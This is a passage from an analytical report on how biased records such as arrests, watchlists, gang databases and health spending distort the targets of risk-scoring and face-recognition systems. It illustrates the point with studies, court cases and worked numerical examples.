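The survey is weakest on crack, which only 32 clients reported obtaining. They described 47% of their suppliers as Black, whereas 79% of the people police arrested for delivering crack were Black. People who inject drugs may buy from different sellers than people who smoke crack. The legal definition of delivery also includes sharing drugs with a friend, which police would rarely detect through undercover purchases.

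Fewer than half of the clients completed the survey, and Black clients were less likely to complete it, but adjusting for this barely changed the heroin estimate. A public defenders' organisation commissioned the report for a court case, which is a reason to check its methods but not to dismiss its figures.

In the journal article that followed, *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006) attributed the disparity to the police's focus on crack, outdoor sales and racially mixed areas. They concluded that neither crime rates nor calls to the police for help explained these priorities.

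Other criminologists disagreed and used 911 calls about drugs as their benchmark. Between 2004 and 2007, when callers described a suspect's race, 64.5% of the suspects were Black, compared with 53% of the people police arrested for drug offences. By this benchmark, police arrested fewer Black people than expected.

The two benchmarks measure different things. People call 911 about drug sales they see and object to, and these are more likely to take place on a street corner than in a flat. Calls can therefore show whether officers responded to complaints, but they are a poor measure of who deals drugs. A model trained on Seattle's arrests to find drug dealers would mostly learn to find street sellers of crack, even if the arrests matched the complaints perfectly.

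### Speeding in ten cities

Speeding is easier to measure than drug dealing. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, used second-by-second records of vehicles' location and speed from about 25 million trips in ten US cities. For each police beat, they calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h over the limit. They then compared these shares with the locations of nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding.

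Drivers sped about as much in mostly white police beats as in mostly non-white ones. An increase of one standard deviation in a beat's speeding was associated with about 70% more stops. But after adjusting for speeding and total driving time, Cai and colleagues found that, on average across the cities, a beat with 75% non-white residents had about 20% more stops than one with 75% white residents.

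That average combines opposite patterns. The same comparison gives nearly three times as many stops in the mostly non-white beat in Mesa, Arizona, but about 45% fewer in Houston. A correction based on the average would be far too small for Mesa and in the wrong direction for Houston. The Houston result is less certain because it disappeared when the researchers used another statistical model.

In every city, police made more than half of their speeding stops in areas with 10% of the residents, so the choice of a few streets can create a disparity in either direction.

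The benchmark has limitations. Drivers whose trips a telematics company records may be more careful than others, although data from a second company showed a somewhat larger average disparity. The trips date from 2019 and early 2020, while the Mesa stops date from 2014 to 2016. The trip data also omit drivers' race, so the comparison is between neighbourhoods.

### Violent crime

Many researchers consider arrests for violence the least biased measure of offending. Police have less discretion over serious violence than over drugs, and the racial make-up of violent offenders reported in the US victim survey roughly matches that of arrestees. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined whether this overall match holds for particular offences and places.

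They analysed nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both Black or white. The incident files give the offender's race even when police arrested nobody, because victims and witnesses can describe the person. The researchers could therefore calculate how often each group's recorded offences led to an arrest:

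| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Tennessee's statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points lower for Black offenders than for white offenders, and much of the difference comes from where people live. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51% of the state's cases with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate reduced the statewide rate for Black offenders much more.

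A tool trained on statewide assault arrests would tend to underestimate reoffending by people like those in Memphis, many of whom are Black. The error in Seattle's drug arrests is in the opposite direction, so the direction of label bias can differ by offence even for the same two groups.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that arrest rates may be low in places where more of the offenders are Black because police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police cooperate less. The data cannot separate these explanations. When they tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race with a regression, even the direction of the effect depended on the mix of cases.

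Arrests track offending most closely for murder. Few murders escape police attention, most lead to an arrest, and the average racial gap within states was only two percentage points. The gap for rape was just as small, but arrests miss most rapists of both races. Victims reported only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults to the police in 2024. If police made arrests in 29% of reported cases, the average across the 16 states, that would be only about 7% of all cases.

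This benchmark is only partly independent, because police wrote the incident files. Some forces may leave out incidents that led to no arrest, and the database does not track complaints that police dismissed as unfounded. The analysis also treats wrongful arrests as correct, and the files list most Hispanic people as white.

### Records from departments that broke the law

Some police records are suspect because a court or government inquiry has found misconduct in the department that made them. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examines 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing tools while under investigation, court supervision or a similar agreement over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful policing. The paper uses "dirty data" to mean records that such practices produced or distorted, including figures that officers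 deliberately manipulated.

The strength of the evidence in "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" varies by jurisdiction. The paper concludes that data shaped by police misconduct had gone directly into Chicago's prediction system. In New Orleans, it finds an extremely high risk that this had happened or could happen. In Maricopa County, Arizona, it finds extensive evidence of misconduct, but officials had disclosed too little about the prediction tools for anyone to assess the risk properly.

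A finding of misconduct is good evidence that some of a department's records are unreliable, but it does not show that a particular model used those records or that they changed its predictions much. If two districts each have 1,000 genuine incidents on file and officers invent another 100 in one of them, that district's share of the records rises from 50% to 52.4%. If the two districts instead have equal crime, but police record 60% of offences in one and 20% in the other, the first district's share is 75% even though every record is true.

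Unlawful policing can also produce accurate entries. An officer who searches someone illegally, finds drugs and records the find has documented a real offence. The records are distorted because they omit people who had drugs but whom nobody searched. To measure the effect on a model, an auditor would need to know which files the developers used, retrain the model without the suspect ones and compare the predictions. The remaining files would still contain other errors, such as those caused by uneven reporting by victims in Bogotá.

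### Bias that stop records hide

Without an outside benchmark, researchers often compare how police treat people of different races after stopping them. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo show that this comparison can hide discrimination if police were biased in deciding whom to stop.

Suppose officers observe 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians who behave in the same ways. In each group, 100 people look clearly suspicious and another 100 behave ambiguously. Officers stop everyone who looks clearly suspicious, but among those who behave ambiguously, they stop only the Black pedestrians.

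| Behaviour | White people stopped | Force used | Black people stopped | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly suspicious | 100 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |

Officers use force in 20% of stops in both groups, so an analyst with only the stop records would find no disparity. Yet officers use force against 40 of the 1,000 Black pedestrians and 20 of the 1,000 white ones. For the same clearly suspicious behaviour, they use force against 30% of Black people and 20% of white people. The extra stops of Black people for ambiguous behaviour seldom lead to force, so they lower the average rate of force for Black people and hide this difference.

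An analyst who knew how each person had behaved could find the disparity among people whose behaviour was clearly suspicious, but not among those whose behaviour was ambiguous, because there are no stops of white people for ambiguous behaviour to compare. Stop records, however, contain the officer's account of the behaviour, which may be written more to justify the stop than to describe what the person did.

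Knox and colleagues derive the size of this error and a range for the true disparity, which depends on how biased the stops were. They apply their method to New York's use-of-force records and show that the usual comparison can severely underestimate discrimination. Narrowing the range requires information about people whom police saw but did not stop, which administrative records don't include.

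The same gap limits attempts to correct a model. In *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that, among the people they stopped, New York police searched Black people far more often than others, although stops of Black people were the least likely to end in an arrest or summons. This is consistent with the lower search threshold that can cause bias reversal. The researchers reweight the data so that searched and unsearched people resemble each other. This addresses the decision to search, but it cannot correct for bias in choosing whom to stop, because the data include only people who were stopped.

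### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, checked the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 against any new charges they faced within two years. Among defendants who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated Black people as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white people. White defendants who did face new charges were more likely than Black defendants who did to have been rated low risk.

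Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis. The tool's defenders argued that a tool is fair if defendants with the same score have the same chance of rearrest, whether they are Black or white. COMPAS met that standard. Researchers later proved that an imperfect tool cannot meet this standard and also have equal error rates across groups if the groups' rearrest rates differ.

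Angwin and colleagues used new charges as their benchmark because COMPAS's creators had done the same. Both groups therefore scored the tool against police and prosecutors' records, and neither measured target-specification error.

For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 500 reoffend. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B, regardless of their risk rating, and arrest nobody else. A tool rates 500 people in group A and 250 in group B as high risk.

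| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrests among high-risk people | 240 of 500 (48%) | 120 of 250 (48%) |
| High-risk ratings among people without a rearrest | 260 of 600 (43%) | 130 of 700 (19%) |
| Offenders among high-risk people | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| High-risk ratings among people who did not offend | 200 of 500 (40%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

When the tool is scored against rearrest, it passes Northpointe's test, because a high-risk rating is right 48% of the time in both groups. It fails ProPublica's, because the false alarm rate is 43% in one group and 19% in the other. When the tool is scored against offending, it fails both tests. A high-risk rating is right 60% of the time in group A and 80% in group B, and the gap in false alarm rates is wider than it was for rearrest.

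If police caught the same share of offenders in both groups, Northpointe's test would give the same result for offending as for rearrest. The Broward data cannot show whether they did. The answer may differ between COMPAS's scores for violence and for crime in general, because arrests for assault and for drug dealing err in opposite directions.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that a fairness constraint could make COMPAS's predictions of actual offending more accurate. They are responding to critics who say that such constraints make COMPAS less accurate and so endanger the public. They reply that error rates are a bad measure of this danger when the outcome is itself biased. Blum and Stangl's theorem shows that the improvement in accuracy is possible, but data on recorded reoffending cannot confirm it.

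They also assert that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. That is too strong for violent crime, where victim surveys provide evidence independent of the police. It is closer to the truth for offences with no victim to describe the offender.

### Convictions and violent offences as labels

One proposed remedy is to train risk tools on convictions, which many developers already do. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues, 2025) reviews eleven machine-learning studies, of which seven define reoffending by convictions and two by arrests. The paper's model also uses convictions, from a UK police database.

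A conviction requires stronger proof than an arrest, so conviction records exclude many innocent people who were arrested. But they still omit offenders whom police never caught. Suppose two districts each have 100 offenders. Police arrest 60 of them in the heavily patrolled district and 20 in the lightly patrolled one. They also arrest 20 innocent people in the heavily patrolled district. The arrest counts are 80 and 20, a ratio of four to one. If courts convict all the guilty and acquit all the innocent, the conviction counts are 60 and 20. The ratio falls to three to one, although the true ratio of offenders is one to one.

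Courts can also introduce errors. If witnesses in the lightly patrolled district are less willing to testify and a quarter of the guilty defendants there go free, the counts become 60 and 15. The ratio is four to one again, but part of the bias now comes from the courts instead of wrongful arrests. Whether convictions are the better label therefore depends on which errors are larger in a given place.

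Verrey and colleagues acknowledge that old biases can persist in data like theirs, and they propose adjustments that would reduce these biases but not eliminate them. Their plan for using the model could also create a feedback loop. Police would receive a prediction after each conviction and could supervise high-risk people more closely, so they would detect more of those people's offences.

Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe (2022), in *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, are more confident about serious convictions. They cite research that found problems with using past arrests to predict reoffending but did not find the same problem with past convictions for violence. That research concerns the information a tool uses about someone's past, and a better predictor does not correct bias in the outcome the tool is trained to predict.

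Fazel and colleagues also report that their own tool, OxRec, did not systematically overestimate risk among Dutch prisoners and people on probation. They argue that bias against ethnic minorities would probably have been visible because minorities made up a large part of the sample, but an overestimate for one group can cancel an underestimate for another in the overall figures. The check also compared predicted risk with recorded reoffending, so it measured capability error.

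Restricting the label to violent offences avoids the heavy influence of police priorities on drug arrests, but it creates a bias between types of offender. Two people might each have a 20% chance of committing a violent offence that comes to police attention, one a rape and the other an aggravated assault. At the average arrest rates in the 16 states, 29% for rape and 63% for aggravated assault, their chances of rearrest would be about 6% and 13%. A tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate the first person less than half as dangerous as the second. Fogliato and colleagues warn that such scores could lead judges to treat sex offenders too leniently, and suggest either correcting for the difference in arrest rates or building separate tools for particular crimes.

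Narrower labels cover rarer outcomes, which are harder to forecast for individuals. In Broward County, 61% of the people COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend were arrested for a new crime within two years. Of those it rated as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% were later charged with one. A court that switches to a violence-only label may therefore reduce target-specification error but rely on high-risk ratings that are wrong four times out of five.

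## Matching people against watchlists

A *watchlist* is a list of people whom police use a matching system to find. The recorded target for each passer-by is whether that person is on the list, but the intended target is whether police have good reason to stop them. A system that recognised every listed face and nobody else would have no capability error, but it would also find everyone who should not have been listed.

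### From a face to a stop

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with stored photographs. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses it. Software turns each face into a set of numbers and calculates how similar these are to the numbers for each face on the watchlist. If a similarity score reaches a threshold the police have set, officers receive an alert with both images and decide whether to approach the person. Otherwise the system immediately deletes the passer-by's data.

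The system makes a *false match* when it issues an alert for someone who is not the listed person, and a *miss* when a listed person passes without an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. The Met used a threshold of 0.6 from January 2020 to June 2024 and has used 0.64 since late July 2024.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's system on footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, the system falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000 to someone on a watchlist of 10,000 people. With a list of 1,000, it falsely matched about one in 60,000, because a passer-by is less likely to resemble someone on a shorter list.

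In February 2024, the system falsely matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother near London Bridge. A court wanted the brother for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He later received a settlement.

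SW Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that police in Sussex called their system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 of its alerts over three months were for people on the watchlist.

These figures come from street deployments, where nobody can count misses because nobody knows which listed people walked past. Some alerts also remain unresolved. The Metropolitan Police's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has a column for "true" alerts that officers did not confirm. One such alert in Hammersmith in January 2026 was not counted as false, so that day's false alert rate stayed at 0%. Neither the laboratory test nor the street figures measure whether the people on the list belong there.

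### Accuracy for different groups

According to a Met official's evidence, which nobody in the case disputed, the NPL's 2023 test found no statistically significant difference by race or gender in either false or correct matches. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people the Met's system falsely matched on the street between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black. Ten cases is a small sample, but even if half of all passers-by had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about one time in 18.

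The make-up of a watchlist can cause such a gap even when the software is equally accurate for every group. Suppose false matches occur only between people of the same ethnic group, and the software wrongly matches one such pair in 50 million. If a list has 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B, an unlisted passer-by from group A has a one in 6,250 chance of a false match, compared with one in 25,000 for someone from group B. A test with equal numbers of listed faces from each group would show no difference. So if biased arrest data put too many members of one group on a list, unlisted members of that group could also face more false matches.

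Police also search stored photographs after a crime, using an image such as one from a security camera. UK forces make about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people police have taken into custody. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, summarised an NPL test of that system in *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025). When the right person was in the database, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches. But in some circumstances it was more likely to include innocent people from certain demographic groups in its results.

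The Home Office has since bought another algorithm. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes it as highly accurate and without bias, and says forces will be able to start using it in 2027. The new algorithm should reduce the difference between groups among people in the database, but it will not change who is in the database. A search can wrongly return only people whose photographs police have taken. If police arrest innocent people from one group more often, more of the innocent people that any algorithm can return will be from that group.

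Human checks are meant to catch the remaining errors. The police inspectorate for England and Wales reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. A correct match to one of those photographs can still lead police to someone whose face should not have been in the database.

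Essex Police paused its deployments of live systems after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

### When better matching finds more of the wrong people

Suppose a watchlist has 1,000 people on it, 300 of whom should not be there. Each of them walks past a camera once, as do 100,000 people who are not on the list, and police stop everyone the system matches. The system detects 70% of listed people and makes 100 false matches. The police then replace it with one that detects 99% and makes one false match.

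| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Stops of rightly listed people | 490 | 693 |
| Stops of wrongly listed people | 210 | 297 |
| Stops of unlisted people | 100 | 1 |
| Precision against the list | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| Share of stops that are justified | 61% | 70% |
| All wrongful stops | 310 | 298 |

*Precision* is the share of matches that are correct. The new system's precision is almost perfect when measured against the list, but 30% of its stops are still wrongful.

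Better matching removes 99 wrongful stops of unlisted people but adds 87 of wrongly listed people, so the total falls by only 12. If w people are wrongly listed, the change in wrongful stops is 0.29w − 99, so better matching increases wrongful stops when w is more than about 341. With 400 people wrongly listed, for example, wrongful stops would rise from 380 to 397.

The new system also changes who is wrongly stopped. About a third of wrongful stops under the old system affected unlisted people, more or less at random. With the new system, 297 of the 298 wrongful stops affect people who were wrongly listed, and they can expect to be stopped almost every time they pass a camera.

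Police would prevent more wrongful stops by correcting the list than by replacing the system. If they removed half of the 300 wrong entries and kept the old system, wrongful stops would fall to 205, compared with 298 if they replaced the system and left the list alone.

### Audits of gang databases

No audit has to guess at w if someone can compare entries with the files behind them. The California State Auditor did this for CalGang, a database in which police across the state recorded suspected gang members. It held more than 150,000 people in November 2015. An officer generally had to confirm that a person met at least two of ten criteria, although an admission during a jail classification interview was enough by itself. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) gives the share of people for whom police used each criterion when first listing them:

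| Reason for listing | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | 58% |
| Seen with documented gang members | 44% |
| Had gang tattoos | 43% |
| Seen in gang areas | 30% |
| Wore gang dress | 25% |
| Jail classification interview | 24% |
| Arrested for an offence typical of gangs | 11% |
| Displayed gang symbols or hand signs | 7% |
| Named by a reliable informant | 6% |
| Named by an untested informant | 1% |

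The auditor examined 100 people's records at four agencies and found that 13 of them were in the database without adequate support. Of the 563 criteria in the 100 people's records, 131, or 23%, lacked support. One man was listed for admitting gang membership when he was booked into jail, but the booking record showed he had denied it. Across the whole database, 42 people had supposedly been less than a year old when police listed them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members". Police were supposed to delete records after five years unless they added new evidence, but more than 250 people had deletion dates over a century away.

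The 100 records came from only four agencies, so 13% is not a reliable estimate for California as a whole. One of them, the Sonoma County sheriff's office, rejected the findings.

The audit also tested whether the files supported each entry, which is easier to check than whether the person belonged to a gang. A teenager who lives in a gang's area and walks home with a documented member meets two criteria without joining the gang. That teenager's entry can then help put a friend on the list, because the friend has now been seen with a documented gang member. New sightings also restart the five-year clock. This feedback loop can arise without an algorithm, and a matching system that recorded more sightings of listed people would strengthen it.

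Of the people in CalGang, 65% were Hispanic, 20.5% were Black and 8% were white. Hispanic and Black people therefore bear most of the consequences of wrong entries, but these shares do not measure bias in listing. Measuring that bias would require an estimate of gang membership from outside police files, as with the benchmarks for drug dealing and speeding.

Chicago's records were harder to audit because there was no single list. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019) found that the police kept gang information across many internal databases and forms. In a follow-up, the office reported at least 18 such forms and systems, and recalled that the police had no way of telling people they were listed, no appeal process and no regular removal of outdated entries.

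Chicago police could list someone in their gang database because an officer "with special intelligence" on gangs had identified them as a member, according to The Daily Line (2019). Most people on the department's arrest cards had given officers a gang affiliation themselves. But StateScoop's *Chicago police's gang database is disorganized and inaccurate, report finds* says that more than 15,000 people were listed with no specific gang or no reason, and 90 had birthdates before 1901. The missing reasons are a more serious fault than the impossible birthdates, which are easy to spot, because nobody can check whether an entry is right without knowing the reason for it.

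The Met set up London's Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang crime or of becoming its victims, according to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. Police gave each person a red, amber or green risk rating based on arrests, convictions and other intelligence, including social media use, as Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix* describes. Because of this dual purpose, someone at risk of becoming a victim could be listed correctly and still be the wrong target for an officer, landlord or employer who took the matrix for a list of gang members.

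The ICO ordered the Met to make changes in November 2018. It accepted that a gang database could serve a legitimate purpose, but found that the Met had used its Gangs Matrix inconsistently and had seriously breached data protection law. *Gangs Matrix* (Lander, 2018) reports that a disproportionate number of the people on the database were young Black men. IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws* reports that the Met had failed to distinguish perpetrators from victims and had shared too much information with other organisations.

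The Met removed 374 names from the Matrix but maintained that it had saved lives. A separate review by the London mayor's policing office (MOPAC) made nine recommendations, and MOPAC (2021) later set out what the Met had done about each. The removals show that the police could shorten the list once a regulator made them review it, something the designers of a matching algorithm could not have done for them.

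### Who may be on a London watchlist

The Met's rules for live face recognition watchlists are stricter in some respects than those for a gang database. At a crime hotspot, police may list people wanted by the courts, people they reasonably suspect of a serious crime or of a type of offence common at that hotspot, and some people under court orders that they could be arrested for breaching. They may also list offenders supervised by several agencies to protect the public. They may list a missing person, a vulnerable person or a victim of serious crime if they have specific intelligence that the person is likely to be nearby. Across 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the lists averaged 15,537 people, and the cameras scanned 1.7 million faces.

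These rules allow two kinds of mistake. Police may list someone who does not meet them, for example because the file still shows a warrant that a court has withdrawn. Police may also follow the rules exactly and still list an innocent person, because reasonable suspicion requires much less evidence than proof.

Some people on watchlists have also committed no new offence. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or notification requirements. About 8% of the stops succeeded if the aim was to find offenders who were breaking their conditions, but all of them did if it was to check on every registered sex offender at a crowded event. The software performed equally well under either aim, so the size of the target-specification error depends on which aim one accepts.

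The first four deployments in the Met's log for 2026 show a similar pattern. They produced 33 alerts, all counted as true. Fifteen led to an arrest, four to some other outcome and 14 to no action. Police may take no action against someone who was correctly listed, for example because that person was obeying a court order, but the log has no column to separate such people from those listed by mistake. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people the Met's cameras flagged in the year to September 2025 were not wanted criminals.

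Two court rulings have dealt with whom the police may put on a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in *Bridges*, partly because the force's policy lacked clear criteria for listing people, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). In April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed a challenge to the Met's policy by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The judges held that the policy's rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

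The 2026 ruling is narrow. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty, and the judges said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. A clear rule does not guarantee correct entries. CalGang had one too, but officers listed people who did not meet it.

### The police case for better matching

Police argue that face recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss, and that better software means fewer mistaken stops. The Metropolitan Police credits it with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 (*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). Over a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The force reported no arrests following a false alert.

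The example supports much of this argument. With the same list and the same number of people passing the cameras, the new system makes 203 more justified stops and 12 fewer wrongful ones. Keeping the old system would protect some wrongly listed people, but it would also miss more wanted people and stop more unlisted ones. An officer working from memory or a printed photograph would also rely on someone's decision about whom to look for.

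In London, though, only 0.56% of alerts are false, so better matching can reduce errors only slightly. At that rate, listing errors cause more wrongful alerts than matching errors if more than about one in 180 correctly matched people should not have been listed. The rate of unsupported entries in California's sample was more than 20 times that. Watchlists built largely from court warrants and orders may well have far fewer listing errors, but the false alert rate does not measure them.

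The Met raised its threshold in 2024, which may account for part of London's improvement, and that part would not have had the side effect in the example. Better software and a higher threshold both reduce false matches, but better software also finds more of the people on the list, including those who are wrongly listed. A higher threshold by itself makes the system miss more of them.

The case for better matching is much stronger for a police force that uses stops to correct its records. If officers discover after a stop that an entry is wrong and delete it, they stop each wrongly listed person at most once. Over many passes, the old and new systems would then both stop all 300 of them once, though the new one would do so sooner. If nobody corrects the list, a wrongly listed person who passes the cameras ten times can expect seven stops under the old system and about ten under the new one.

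It is weakest when better accuracy leads to wider use. In the example, if police use the new system just 5% more than the old one, it causes more wrongful stops. If they use it twice as much, wrongful stops rise from 310 to 596, but justified stops also rise from 490 to 1,386. Whether this is better depends on how one weighs finding a wanted person against stopping an innocent one.

Police use of live face recognition is growing in England and Wales. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces used it, according to POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, that police made 173 arrests, and that the Met plans similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. The Met counted one false alert in Croydon but had not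 released its full evaluation by June, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The government is also paying to triple the number of camera vans. The Met announced its plan to scale up as it reported that no false alert had led to an arrest, but none of this proves that accuracy caused the growth.

The Home Office also plans to use live face recognition for immigration enforcement. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, warns that errors in immigration records could wrongly flag people, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Accurate matching would not protect a lawful resident whose record wrongly shows no right to stay.

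In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes all police use of face recognition. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the group's view that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. That objection is to surveillance itself, so it would apply even to a watchlist with no wrong names.

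The UK government intends to legislate on police use of facial recognition. Its proposals include a watchdog that could seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules, and independent tests of the technology for bias by age, gender and race. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), from the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but asks who will judge whether a particular use works and what oversight will involve in practice. Tests of the software will measure false matches and misses, but the watchdog would also have to inspect the watchlists to find wrong entries.

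Such an inspection does not have to be large. An auditor could take a random sample of correct matches and check the file behind each entry, as California's auditor did. If the files supported every entry in a sample of about 530, the auditor could be 95% confident that unsupported entries caused fewer wrongful alerts than false matches did at London's 2025 rate. The auditor would still need other evidence, such as the outcomes of later investigations, to learn how many properly listed suspects were innocent.

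## Health care and tax audits: changing the target on the same data

Police files omit most offending, so researchers can rarely train one model on arrests and another on offending and compare the people each one selects. Health care and tax records allow something close to that comparison, because researchers can change the target and keep everything else the same. Hospitals record how ill patients are as well as how much their treatment costs. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random and checks almost every line of them.

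### A health score that predicts spending

Many US health systems offer patients with complex needs additional help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places on these programmes are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

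The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The recorded target, spending, stood in for the intended target, need for care.

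Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar health care costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who tested the score only against spending would have found little sign of racial bias.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital put people forward automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

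The gap arises because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work, child care and distrust of doctors. They also cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

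A perfect forecast of spending would reproduce these differences, so nearly all of the racial gap in health is target-specification error. But the count of conditions is also an institutional record. It includes a condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so patients who see doctors less often may have unrecorded illnesses. If unrecorded illness is more common among Black patients, the true gap is larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

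Obermeyer and colleagues measured the gap in programme places by simulating swaps at the 97th-percentile cutoff. Whenever a White patient just above the cutoff was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two. They continued until the next two patients were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The often-quoted 46.5% figure does not predict what a better model would achieve. The swaps used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which no hospital can know in advance. They also only exchanged Black and White patients around the cutoff, rather than ranking everyone by illness.

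### Three labels for the same patients

To find a realistic alternative, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race. The table shows what share of all costs and conditions belonged to the patients each model placed in its top 3%, and how many of those patients were Black.

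| Model trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. Since the patients, inputs and training method were the same, the label must account for the change.

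The model trained on chronic conditions captured about 40% more of those conditions than the model trained on total cost, but about a quarter less of the spending. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as performing similarly on all the outcomes, which is fair for avoidable costs but not for the other two. A hospital that wanted to find its most expensive patients would have done worse with the model trained on conditions.

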